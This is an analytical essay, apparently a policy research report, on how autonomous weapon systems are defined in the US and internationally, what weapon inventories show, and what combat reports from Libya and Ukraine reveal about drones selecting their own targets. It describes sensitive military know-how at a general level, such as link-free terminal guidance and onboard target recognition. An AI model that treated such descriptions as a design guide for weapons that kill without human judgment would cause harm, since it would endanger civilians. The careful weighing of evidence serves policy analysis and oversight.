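In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat the American and Red Cross (ICRC) definitions as versions of one "standard view", since both depend on who selects and engages the target. The two institutions differ more over policy. The ICRC wants binding international rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The US government has consistently opposed that phrase because, Horowitz explains, it implies more supervision than many ordinary guided weapons have.

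Britain used to set a much higher threshold for calling a system autonomous. In a 2017 doctrine document, the Ministry of Defence required such a system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The radar-hunting Harpy would fall far short of that standard. The same document stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. The definition made this claim easy to make, and Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose it for that reason. A 2022 document loosened the definition, though it remained stricter than the American one, and repeated the denial for armed autonomous aircraft.

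The UN's expert group on these weapons has come close to the American wording. Lundgren and Wood quote its 2026 report, which defines a *lethal* autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by its operator. In one passage they call the definition agreed and in another "not yet universally agreed", so it is safest to treat it as the group's latest draft. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reported in March that international forums had no agreed definition.

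The words about loss of life may exclude few weapons. Lundgren and Wood point out that a weapon built only to destroy objects can still kill, for instance if wreckage from something it shoots down lands on a town. The Phalanx also seems to count, since it can fire at crewed aircraft.

### The formation that scatters

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" even if an operator has not picked out each member. The directive's glossary gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example. The term does not cover general classes of target or specific types, such as one model of tank.

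Tan tests this distinction with a hypothetical attack. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan asks whether the swarm may now hunt the tanks one by one, and thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

The answer seems to depend on whether the tanks have been tracked since the commander chose them. If a reconnaissance drone has followed all ten tanks in a formation without a break, each is still one of the ten that the commander chose, wherever it has gone, and the swarm is carrying out that choice. If nobody has followed them, the swarm can only look for objects that resemble tanks. At 30 kilometres an hour a tank covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the ten could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres,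 and the software could mistake another unit's tank in that circle for one of them. The commander has then in effect chosen a type of target within an area rather than a specific target group, so the swarm is selecting its own targets and has become an autonomous weapon.

In an intermediate case, the commander has good reason to believe that there are no other tanks in the circle, so the swarm will probably find only the ten it was sent to attack. The directive allows similar reasoning for missiles that lock on after launch. But the reasoning is weaker for a long search, since other vehicles can drive into the area in the meantime.

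The directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended, or else to break off or ask the operator. A swarm sent to attack a formation where it was last seen must therefore stop or ask if the formation has moved. But if the commander intended the swarm to find the tanks wherever they hid in an area, the rule allows it to keep searching there. A brigade that planned such a search would be planning to use an autonomous weapon, so it would need one that had passed the senior reviews.

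Tan also finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then attacked the tanks unlawfully. In the bomber example, Horowitz holds the commander who authorised the mission accountable. His view is easier to accept when the order named a type of target from the start than when it named a formation that no longer exists. Tan proposes that the Pentagon specify how tightly bounded a target group must be. Most of these cases would be settled by a rule that the commander's choice of targets lapses once the weapon can no longer tell them from others of the same type.

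### One drone, two categories

Under the US definitions, the same weapon can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how it is used. The US arms company Anduril makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which according to Tan can recognise and track targets on their own and coordinate with one another through the company's Lattice software. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must decide whether to attack once an Altius has found a possible target, and a drone used that way is semi-autonomous.

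The directive's wording allows for this. It defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to do. A drone that could attack on its own, but that the army intends to use only with an operator's approval, seems to fit both definitions. The flowchart settles such cases by intention, so a weapon intended only for semi-autonomous use needs no senior review. Officials are supposed to document that intention before development and again before fielding, and commanders need specific approval to go beyond it.

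If only standing orders forbid a drone to attack without approval, a new order is enough to lift the restriction. The restriction is firmer if it is built into the drone's software, because someone has to rewrite the software to remove it.

The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the US company AeroVironment, is a weaker example. Earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the radio link, but operators still flew them by hand for most of the flight. Even if operators had relied more on the automatic guidance, the Switchblade would not have been autonomous under the US definition, because a person would still have picked the target. At most, it would have counted as semi-autonomous rather than as a hand-guided munition, which the directive does not cover.

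A government can apply a line based on intention to its own weapons because its officials can read their own orders. The line is much less useful for judging anyone else's weapons. For example, analysts and the manufacturer still disagree about whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drone acted autonomously in Libya, and the drone's specifications aren't enough to resolve the disagreement.

### Targeting software as a weapon

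In all these cases the weapon is something that flies. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that the decision to strike is moving into orchestration software, which combines sensor data from individual machines and assigns them targets. They want the term "autonomous weapon system" to cover any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. They expect such software to work without an operator soon, but do not claim that it generally does so today.

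The proposal would cover a hypothetical program that analyzes video from 50 reconnaissance drones, picks out vehicles and assigns each one to one of ten munitions, which then dive on their assigned targets. Because the munitions don't select targets, an official who reviewed each model of munition separately might approve them all as semi-autonomous, and nobody would review the program that chooses the targets.

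The current directive arguably covers this case already. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only what an operator has selected, and the glossary defines an operator as a person. (The 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, used the phrase "human operator", but dropping "human" in 2023 seems to have changed nothing.) No person selected these vehicles, so the program and the munitions together are an autonomous weapon. The gap appears if officials treat the program as a separate product, because the directive doesn't apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Bondar and Mande's definition would close this gap.

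It could also mean one review for the program instead of one for every munition it might control. But developers change software far more often than they change airframes, and every substantial change to the algorithms would require another review. The Pentagon would have to decide which updates were substantial, or the reviews could take up much of the time the software was meant to save.

Bondar and Mande add a sentence that makes the proposal too broad. They write that the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That would include a program that schedules aircraft repairs, because returning a bomber to service can lead to a kill, even though the program selects no targets. Their definition is much narrower because it requires the software both to select and to engage targets.

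The narrower version still fits two cases awkwardly. One is cyber warfare. A program that picks an enemy computer and disables it has selected and engaged a target, but the directive has excluded cyber weapons since 2012. Horowitz told reporters that other policies already govern them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The Pentagon could keep that exclusion and adopt the rest of the proposal.

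The other is software that only recommends. If a program lists 40 targets and an officer approves them all in a minute, a person has technically selected them, so the definition doesn't apply. Tan sees a similar uncertainty about "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for the use of AI agents that plan and carry out a series of actions alongside military staff. Extending the definition to every program that advises a commander would make it too broad again. The requirement for appropriate human judgment seems better suited to these cases, since it could apply to how much time and information the officer has.

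### Definitions built from modules

Lundgren and Wood think that even the existing American definition is too broad. Taken literally, it could include a combat dog, arguably a soldier, or a chatbot that chooses people online and sends them propaganda. But because it refers to what a weapon *can* do, a strict reader might say it excludes one that is temporarily broken.

They oppose adding demanding conditions like the British ministry's, because each condition excludes weapons that a rule may need to cover. They propose a base definition with optional parts. The base defines an autonomous weapon as a machine-based weapon system that, when activated and working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Writers of rules then add what matters for their purpose, such as which steps of the kill chain are autonomous, whether the weapon targets people or objects,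 whether it can move, and whether it operates in a swarm. Tan's drones might be described as "an anti-materiel, swarming weapon system with autonomy in finding, tracking and engaging".

The advantage is that different rules can apply to different parts. States could ban weapons that target people and only regulate those that target objects. Lundgren and Wood suggest that weapons that keep learning in the field would probably be illegal because nobody could test them properly, and that they may be worth banning in advance.

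The scheme also differs from the directive in how it treats intention. Lundgren and Wood object to definitions that depend on the purpose of a particular mission. A missile-armed drone sent to take photographs is still the same weapon, and its orders may change during the flight. By that reasoning, an Altius able to attack on its own would be autonomous even if its crew had orders never to let it do so.

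One of the modules is a "level *n*" of autonomy, but it doesn't specify which scale supplies the number. The base definition also uses the word "select" without explaining it, so a commander can't use the scheme to determine whether the scattered tanks are still the target he or she selected. Negotiators could use the scheme to state their disagreements more precisely, but they would still have to agree on which parts a treaty should restrict.

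### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. Bondar and Mande report that it ordered the secretary of defense to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum's aims as faster adoption of AI, systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", and clear accountability.

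The order followed months of argument over AI in weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

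Some in Congress feared that a rushed revision would loosen the rules. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what would reduce the risks to US and allied forces if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the human judgment of commanders and operators. A Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would write a policy and an oversight process for autonomous weapons into law, making both harder for a defense secretary to change alone. The bill's stated policy is still to maximise the use of autonomy as far as practicable.

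A limited search of public sources in early December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no revised directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, issued a revision without publishing it, or published one that the search missed. Without a new text to compare with the 2023 version, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has adopted Tan's suggestions or those of Bondar and Mande.

Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command, meant to bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The article doesn't mention a revised directive, but that is only weak evidence that none exists.

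### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that may injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but states did not meet it. Jurist reports that the convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

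The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few can block what the rest want. The United States and Russia were among the major military powers that opposed the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

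The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and left open whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the result diluted. Both the praise and the criticism are reasonable, because the group now has a deadline for producing a text, but states have postponed the question that divided them.

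By the end of 2028, the group is also supposed to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The governments that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 will be able to block a binding protocol too, unless the parties change how they make decisions.

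## What surveys of existing weapons show

If machines take over an attack one function at a time, an inventory of weapons should show some functions widely automated and others hardly at all. Researchers compiled two large inventories in 2016 and 2017. Both are now historical records, but they are useful for checking how recently machines began selecting targets.

### The SIPRI dataset

Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen spent a year on SIPRI's survey, and by April 2017 their dataset had 381 entries. They looked for weapons and unarmed military robots in 12 large arms-producing countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. They included any system that could perform at least one function by itself in any of Boulanin's five groups, listed in the table below. They used public sources, including industry guides, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find three independent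 sources for each system but often could not, and they colour-coded the entries by reliability.

| Area with an autonomous function | Armed (175 systems) | Unarmed (195) | Unclear if armed (11) | Total (381) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 83 | 184 | 10 | 277 |
| Targeting | 130 | 23 | 1 | 154 |
| Intelligence | 11 | 42 | 3 | 56 |
| Cooperation | 30 | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| Self-maintenance | 16 | 26 | 0 | 42 |

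Across all the systems, autonomy is far more common in movement than in targeting, because nearly all the unarmed systems can steer themselves in some way. Among the armed systems, 130 have some autonomy in targeting and 83 in movement, partly because many of them are air defences, which use autonomy only for targeting. The totals therefore do not clearly support the idea that machines take over the less controversial functions first.

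The 154 systems listed under targeting also differ in what they do. In 50 of them, software found and tracked targets but a person decided whether to fire. Another 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement, mostly to protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. For 31 more, Boulanin and Verbruggen couldn't tell which of these was true. The remaining 24 were surveillance systems that passed on what they found.

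The figure for cooperation rests on an even looser definition, since it includes machines that work alongside troops, for example by following a soldier who wears a radio transmitter. Deployed machines that worked together did little more than exchange or relay sensor and target data. Every system in the dataset that could operate as a swarm or other collective was still being developed or demonstrated.

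The dataset's 381 entries don't include guided missiles or torpedoes, because covering them would have required a separate study. It therefore omits the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile that a crew can send to an area to search for armoured vehicles. Brimstones fired together can also coordinate so that several don't hit the same vehicle. So by 2017 at least one operational weapon could both select targets and cooperate with others of its kind.

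### Roff's three indices

Heather Roff of Arizona State University did include guided missiles in her survey. According to *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), she was responding to a Red Cross request for better data, at a time when delegates to the UN talks kept citing the same two or three weapons. She compiled a database of 284 systems made by major manufacturers in Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany, and recorded which of about 20 capabilities each system had.

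Roff combined these capabilities into three indices. Project slides by Roff and Moyes (2017), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, list what went into each index at an earlier stage, when the database had 256 systems:

- *Self-mobility* covers moving, navigating, persistence and homing in on a target.
- *Self-direction* is mainly about identifying targets, telling them apart in images, ranking them and acquiring them.
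- *Self-determination* covers deciding to engage, sharing information automatically, setting goals, changing those goals, and learning.

Each index is a weighted sum with a maximum of 1. Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had self-determination.

Low scores on this index don't show that hardly any weapons can decide to attack by themselves, because that decision is only one of the five parts of self-determination. If all five counted equally, a weapon that selected and attacked targets alone, but couldn't communicate, plan or learn, would score 0.2, even though it would be fully autonomous under the US definition. The Harpy is roughly such a weapon.

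Roff found that newer work had more to do with communications and target identification, including telling friend from foe, than with hardware. She also saw a push for systems that could learn and change their plans while deployed, so that commanders could give them more tasks and vaguer ones. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* reports that homing was the earliest of the targeting technologies she studied. She expected later weapons to scan the ground and compare objects with a list of approved targets. She thought designers would probably make these weapons wait for a person's approval, but commanders might find the wait too long and drop the requirement.

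The sequence from homing to identification fits the claim of gradual change. Roff forecast the step from identification to attacking without approval, but the survey is not evidence for it.

### Three older weapons that select targets

Machines were selecting targets long before current AI. Target recognition software dates from the 1970s and has mostly worked by comparing sensor data with stored patterns. In 2017 its developers were still using machine learning only in experiments. Some weapons use rules even simpler than pattern matching.

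The Phalanx ship defence gun detects approaching objects by radar. It fires at an object that is getting closer, is on a predicted path to the ship, and is moving at a speed between two limits that the crew can adjust. According to the US Navy's description, quoted by Saxon (2016) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, the gun does everything from searching for a target to checking that it has been destroyed, which is nearly the whole kill chain. The principle goes back to the Mark 56, an automatic air defence system that engineers at Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented during the Second World War. By 2017 at least 89 countries had automatic air defences of some kind.

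The rule doesn't distinguish a missile from a crewed aircraft on the same course at the same speed, and guns of this type seldom carry equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. The main safeguards against such mistakes are the Phalanx's purpose and surroundings. It protects a small zone around a ship, and not much else flies straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. The Centurion C-RAM, a land-based relative, can fire only at incoming projectiles, whereas the Phalanx can also fire at fast boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen think the Centurion is more restricted because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is greater on land.

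A sailor also supervises the gun, but supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In 1988 the Aegis combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed that an approaching aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress, mistook the aircraft, Iran Air Flight 655, for an attacking warplane and shot it down.

Active protection systems do a similar job for tanks and other armoured vehicles. The oldest of the 17 models in the SIPRI dataset dates from 1978. A radar, infrared or ultraviolet sensor detects an incoming rocket or missile, a computer checks its speed and path, and the system fires small rockets or something like a shotgun blast to destroy or deflect it. Nobody could approve each shot in time. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away, while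 one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from 10 metres away.

The crew can switch the system off, so in theory a human is on the loop, but in practice no one supervises individual shots. The system's actions are limited because it responds only to projectiles approaching its own vehicle. The main danger is to people nearby, since many models use explosives, and this was one reason the United States had not formally fielded one by 2017. When used on uncrewed vehicles, the Israeli Trophy reportedly shuts down if the link to the operator fails. With attack drones, by contrast, people usually cite a lost link as a reason to give the machine more autonomy.

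The Harpy is harder to place among these weapons because it attacks instead of defending and nobody needs to watch it. Israel developed it after the 1982 Lebanon war, in which Israeli forces had used decoy drones and radar-homing missiles against air defences. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) explains that the Harpy dives only on radar signals that fit its settings, and that it breaks off and goes back to waiting if the radar goes silent. It is limited by the type of target, the search area set before launch and the length of the flight.

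A crude rule is enough for all three weapons because their targets have a feature that few other things share, such as a collision course at high speed or an air defence radar's signal. Soldiers have no such feature, and the only weapons in the SIPRI dataset that could detect human targets, robotic sentry guns, recognised people mainly by heat and movement and could not tell soldiers from civilians. The long record of the Phalanx and the Harpy is therefore poor evidence that machines can reliably select people.

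### Later inventories

The 2023 catalogue by Bode and Watts covers 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states had acquired. All 24 appeared to have some automatic navigation, and at least eight were said to have software that recognises targets or other objects. Navigation was again more common than target recognition, this time in a survey of weapons alone. Manufacturers advertised most of the 24 as keeping a human in the loop.

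The eight include the American Switchblade 300, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Russian KUB-BLA, but none of the four loitering munitions, all Israeli, that SIPRI had listed in 2017 as able to find and attack targets alone. So recognition software, or at least the claim to have it, had spread well beyond the Harpy and similar weapons. The software was not necessarily very advanced, since Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 weapons, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3.

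The types of target had changed more clearly. The first loitering munitions hunted radars, but 14 of the 24 could carry a warhead designed for attacks on people, and manufacturers promoted several for fighting in cities. Bode and Watts, writing for the ICRC in 2023, added that the Lancet-3 can attack objects that may not be military by nature. This wider range of targets doesn't make the weapons autonomous if an operator picks every target, but any of them that began selecting its own targets would lack the Harpy's main safeguard, a narrow and usually military type of target.

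*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) reviews weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and describes the progress of the previous five to ten years as unprecedented. It uses "truly autonomous" to mean uncrewed, which would include a drone flown entirely by remote control. Its conclusion therefore can't be compared with SIPRI's count of 49 systems able to attack without an operator's direct involvement. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is still no universally accepted benchmark for full autonomy. Two surveys can therefore disagree simply because they define autonomy differently.

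### Why the counts are uncertain

Much of the information comes from manufacturers, who have reasons to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and play it down to diplomats. Israel Aerospace Industries advertised that its Harpy, the standard example of an autonomous weapon, "operates autonomously, detecting, engaging and destroying" enemy radars. But when Saxon asked in 2015, the company replied that there is always a "man-in-the-loop" when its weapons acquire targets. Both statements could be true if customers use the weapon more cautiously than its design requires, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

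Other entries are incomplete because of secrecy. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, neither the US government nor the manufacturer had released much about the Phoenix Ghost, an American loitering munition. Taiwan rarely publishes specifications for its drones. The public may well know least about the weapons with the most sensitive software, in which case the surveys would underestimate autonomy. Advertising leads them to overestimate it, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

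Yes-or-no coding hides changes within a function. Most of the systems that SIPRI recorded as navigating autonomously followed coordinates that a person had entered, while a few newer ones could plan a route. Both count as a yes, so the total of 277 would stay the same even if every drone in the first group could plan its own route.

Counting models also doesn't measure how many weapons armies have or use. Bode and Watts's catalogue has one entry for the Switchblade 300, which won most of the orders in a US Army programme, and one for the Battlehawk, a competitor that apparently never went into full production. They stress that a listed capability may never have been used.

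The SIPRI dataset and the 2023 catalogue cover different kinds of system, and each describes a single moment, so comparing them does not give a rate of change. SIPRI also included only systems that already had an autonomous function, so 49 out of 381 is not the share of all weapons that could attack by themselves.

### From past spread to the next step

The surveys support a modest version of the claim that autonomy grew gradually. Functions became automatic at different times and in different weapons. Machines selected targets in narrow roles for decades, and this did not quickly lead to machines that could search for any kind of target. Adoption sometimes went backwards. Germany, Britain and the United States all started programmes for loitering munitions that could attack by themselves, then cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of the controversy.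 The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it couldn't control at all times.

Although these functions have spread gradually, the next step could be large. In the 50 SIPRI systems where a person made the decision to fire, software could already do much of the work that comes before it. Removing the approval might take little new technology, at least where the software can also control the firing. DODAAM, which makes the South Korean sentry gun Super aEgis II, designed it to fire without approval. When prospective buyers worried about mistakes, the company added modes that keep a person involved. DODAAM says that all its current users make the gun wait for a person. If a user changed that setting, the gun would go from semi-autonomous to autonomous, but its entry in an inventory of capabilities would stay the same.

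## What combat shows about weapons that choose their own targets

Only reports from combat, not inventories, can show whether an army has ever let a weapon select its own targets. Since 2021, about half a dozen reports have described machines doing so without an operator. The evidence behind them ranges from captured computers to one engineer's recollection.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that combat drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down convoys of the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar a year earlier, as forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued his retreating troops. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. The manufacturer,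 STM, replied that the drone can't select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button.

The panel's wording leaves open whether the Kargu-2 selected targets in Libya. The panel wrote "or", so a piloted drone may have hit any given convoy. It reported that the weapon could attack without a link, but not that any had done so, and it published no flight log to show which mode the crews had used. It also didn't state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone by itself. An opinion article, The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), treats the case as settled, but nobody has shown publicly that the Kargu-2 selected targets there.

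### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Terminal guidance, the kind of autonomy with the best evidence behind it, doesn't involve choosing a target. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russia first used machine vision on the Lancet-3 loitering munition in mid to late 2023. The institute judged in June 2025 that drones with machine vision still couldn't tell targets apart on their own.

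CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, follows a target. The operator locks on to the target, and software tracks it in the camera image and corrects the drone's course. If the link to the operator fails, the drone continues the attack. The software follows a moving, high-contrast shape and cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor, so hitting the right target depends on the operator's choice.

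CSIS found that this limited function is now standard on every mass-produced version of the Molniya. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets. The Molniya initially cost about $300, while the Lancet costs about $50,000, more than 160 times as much.

It can be hard for outside observers to tell whether software or a person was steering. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that a function called "Ira" "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. The Lancet's manufacturer, ZALA Aero, has also reported hits on fast Ukrainian sea drones, which might suggest software control. But Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of one such strike told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's.

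### How much terminal guidance helps

CSIS estimated in 2025 that drones in Ukraine succeed 10 to 20 percent of the time without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent of the time with it. If these estimates are even roughly right, an army needs five to ten drones for each hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than one and a half with it, a gain that few improvements to the drone itself could match.

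The public record seems to contain no count that compares the same drones against similar targets with terminal guidance switched on and off. Reported improvements may also be misleading because of what people count as an attempt. Suppose a unit launches 100 ordinary drones and 15 hit, a rate of 15 percent. It then launches 100 drones with terminal guidance. Forty crash or are shot down before the operator can lock on to a target, and 45 of the remaining 60 hit. The unit could truthfully report that 75 percent of its locked-on drones hit, five times the old rate, but the rate per launch is 45 percent, three times the old one.

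Crews may also save the better drones for the best pilots or the most valuable targets, which would change the comparison again. A photo caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives success rates "as high as 95%" for Ukrainian interceptor drones with AI assistance. That is a best case with no matching figure for interceptors without AI. These drones also chase other drones through open sky, where the software has little else to mistake for the target.

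So terminal guidance very probably helps a great deal against jamming, but nobody has published a reliable measurement of how much.

### The "Terminator mode" test of 2024

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported a claim that drones had killed soldiers without anyone controlling them. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center and spoke at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London. He described a single test carried out about two years earlier.

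SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* reports that a crew programmed ten quadcopters to fly several kilometres to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. On arrival they switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which their software found targets and attacked them. The drones sent back no video, and nobody could call them off. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. As with the Harpy, people chose the area and time of the attack and the software chose the targets, but the Harpy attacks only radars.

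Without video, the crew couldn't know what the drones had done. They later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the test drones had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck.

That inference may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. Artillery and other drones were also killing people on this heavily contested part of the front, and a body found afterwards isn't enough to establish which weapon was responsible. The inspection crew may have seen stronger evidence, such as quadcopter wreckage beside the truck, but none has been made public. Ten drones apparently hit about three targets, and no published account explains whether the others missed, crashed, found nothing or dived on the same truck. The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test around mid-2024, while SOFX places it during a Ukrainian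 counteroffensive, which would fit the summer of 2023 better.

Kokhanovskyy has a stake in the subject. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step, and he thinks Ukraine should relax its rules. But he seems unlikely to have invented his account, because he gave it at an embassy event and it describes something those rules now forbid.

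UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence to date that soldiers have died this way, and Kyiv hasn't confirmed them. Other accounts state the claim more firmly, though he is their only source. *Line Crossed?* begins by reporting that a manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings and only later adds "if true". OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls them the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. Some such test probably took place, since it required little beyond recognition software and a drone without a link, but the deaths are less certain.

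### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled nearby in trucks. President Zelensky said the service had used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. The targets were parked bombers and other large aircraft that planners had chosen in advance.

The SBU said afterwards that when some of the drones lost their signal, software flew them along a planned route to their designated targets. The software was a fallback for a broken link, much like terminal guidance but over a longer distance.

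Satellite images and the SBU's own videos confirm that the attack happened. Only the SBU has described what the software did, and it didn't reveal how many drones had relied on the software. But even by the SBU's account, people chose the targets, so Spiderweb isn't an example of a weapon choosing its own targets.

### The V2U

There is better evidence about the V2U, a Russian winged drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms, because Ukraine has the wreckage. According to CSIS, V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, so an operator could at least sometimes reach them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication.

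A person can't approve a target for a drone that can't receive orders. Such a drone isn't necessarily autonomous, because it might only fly to fixed coordinates. But the V2U also carries a small Nvidia computer and reportedly runs a neural network that can pick out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity in the camera image. The later V2Us therefore probably selected targets by themselves, and CSIS concludes in its summary that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

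CSIS adds that the V2U picks out objects by their contrast, shape and motion rather than by identifying what they are. If so, it would have little basis for telling an army lorry from a bus.

The evidence for the most dramatic incident is weaker. CSIS describes seven V2Us that left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. It treats this as a sign that the drones had selected the target themselves. But the drones intercepted over the following two months still had modems, so the seven probably had them too, and an operator could have sent them the new target. The circling would have looked the same from the ground either way.

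### The Hornet

In June 2026 Ukraine attacked supply routes to Crimea with drones that included the American-made Hornet. Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times that Hornets were powered entirely by AI and had locked on to targets and struck "all without human intervention". He gave no source for this. Drones with terminal guidance also lock on to a target after a person has chosen it.

Russian media have carried two accounts of the American Hornet drone by Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer of a Russian drone centre. In July, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Фещук, 2026) quoted him as saying that the Americans had handed the choice of target to program code, which might hit a bus full of children. In October, Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) reported that he had dismissed the Hornet's "smart AI" as a myth and said that the drone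 used preset algorithms for navigation and recognising objects.

Both statements can be true, because a simple preset algorithm can select a target, as the Phalanx gun's has done for decades. But they serve different purposes, since the first presents Ukraine's drones as a danger to civilians and the second presents them as unimpressive. Neither report mentions a captured Hornet or any other evidence of how the drone selects targets.

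*Meet the Drones Attacking Russia*, a June article by Korshak (2026) on the same Ukrainian campaign, lists the Hornet among the aircraft involved and says that success "comes down to the pilots". That is a general comment about aviation, so it doesn't show whether Hornets choose their own targets either. For now, the claim that they do is unsupported.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The most detailed case so far is from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone flying towards a petrol station hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told the New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station, and that its software was choosing the exact target, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, *A drone killed three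 Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the reasons for thinking that no pilot was involved. The drones investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators also found Nvidia minicomputers inside the drones. The unencrypted data on one included pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that, according to the Ukrainian experts, showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

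Some of this has outside support. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two drones that hadn't exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products. But the interpretation of the code comes only from the Ukrainian side, and Meduza points out that the Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

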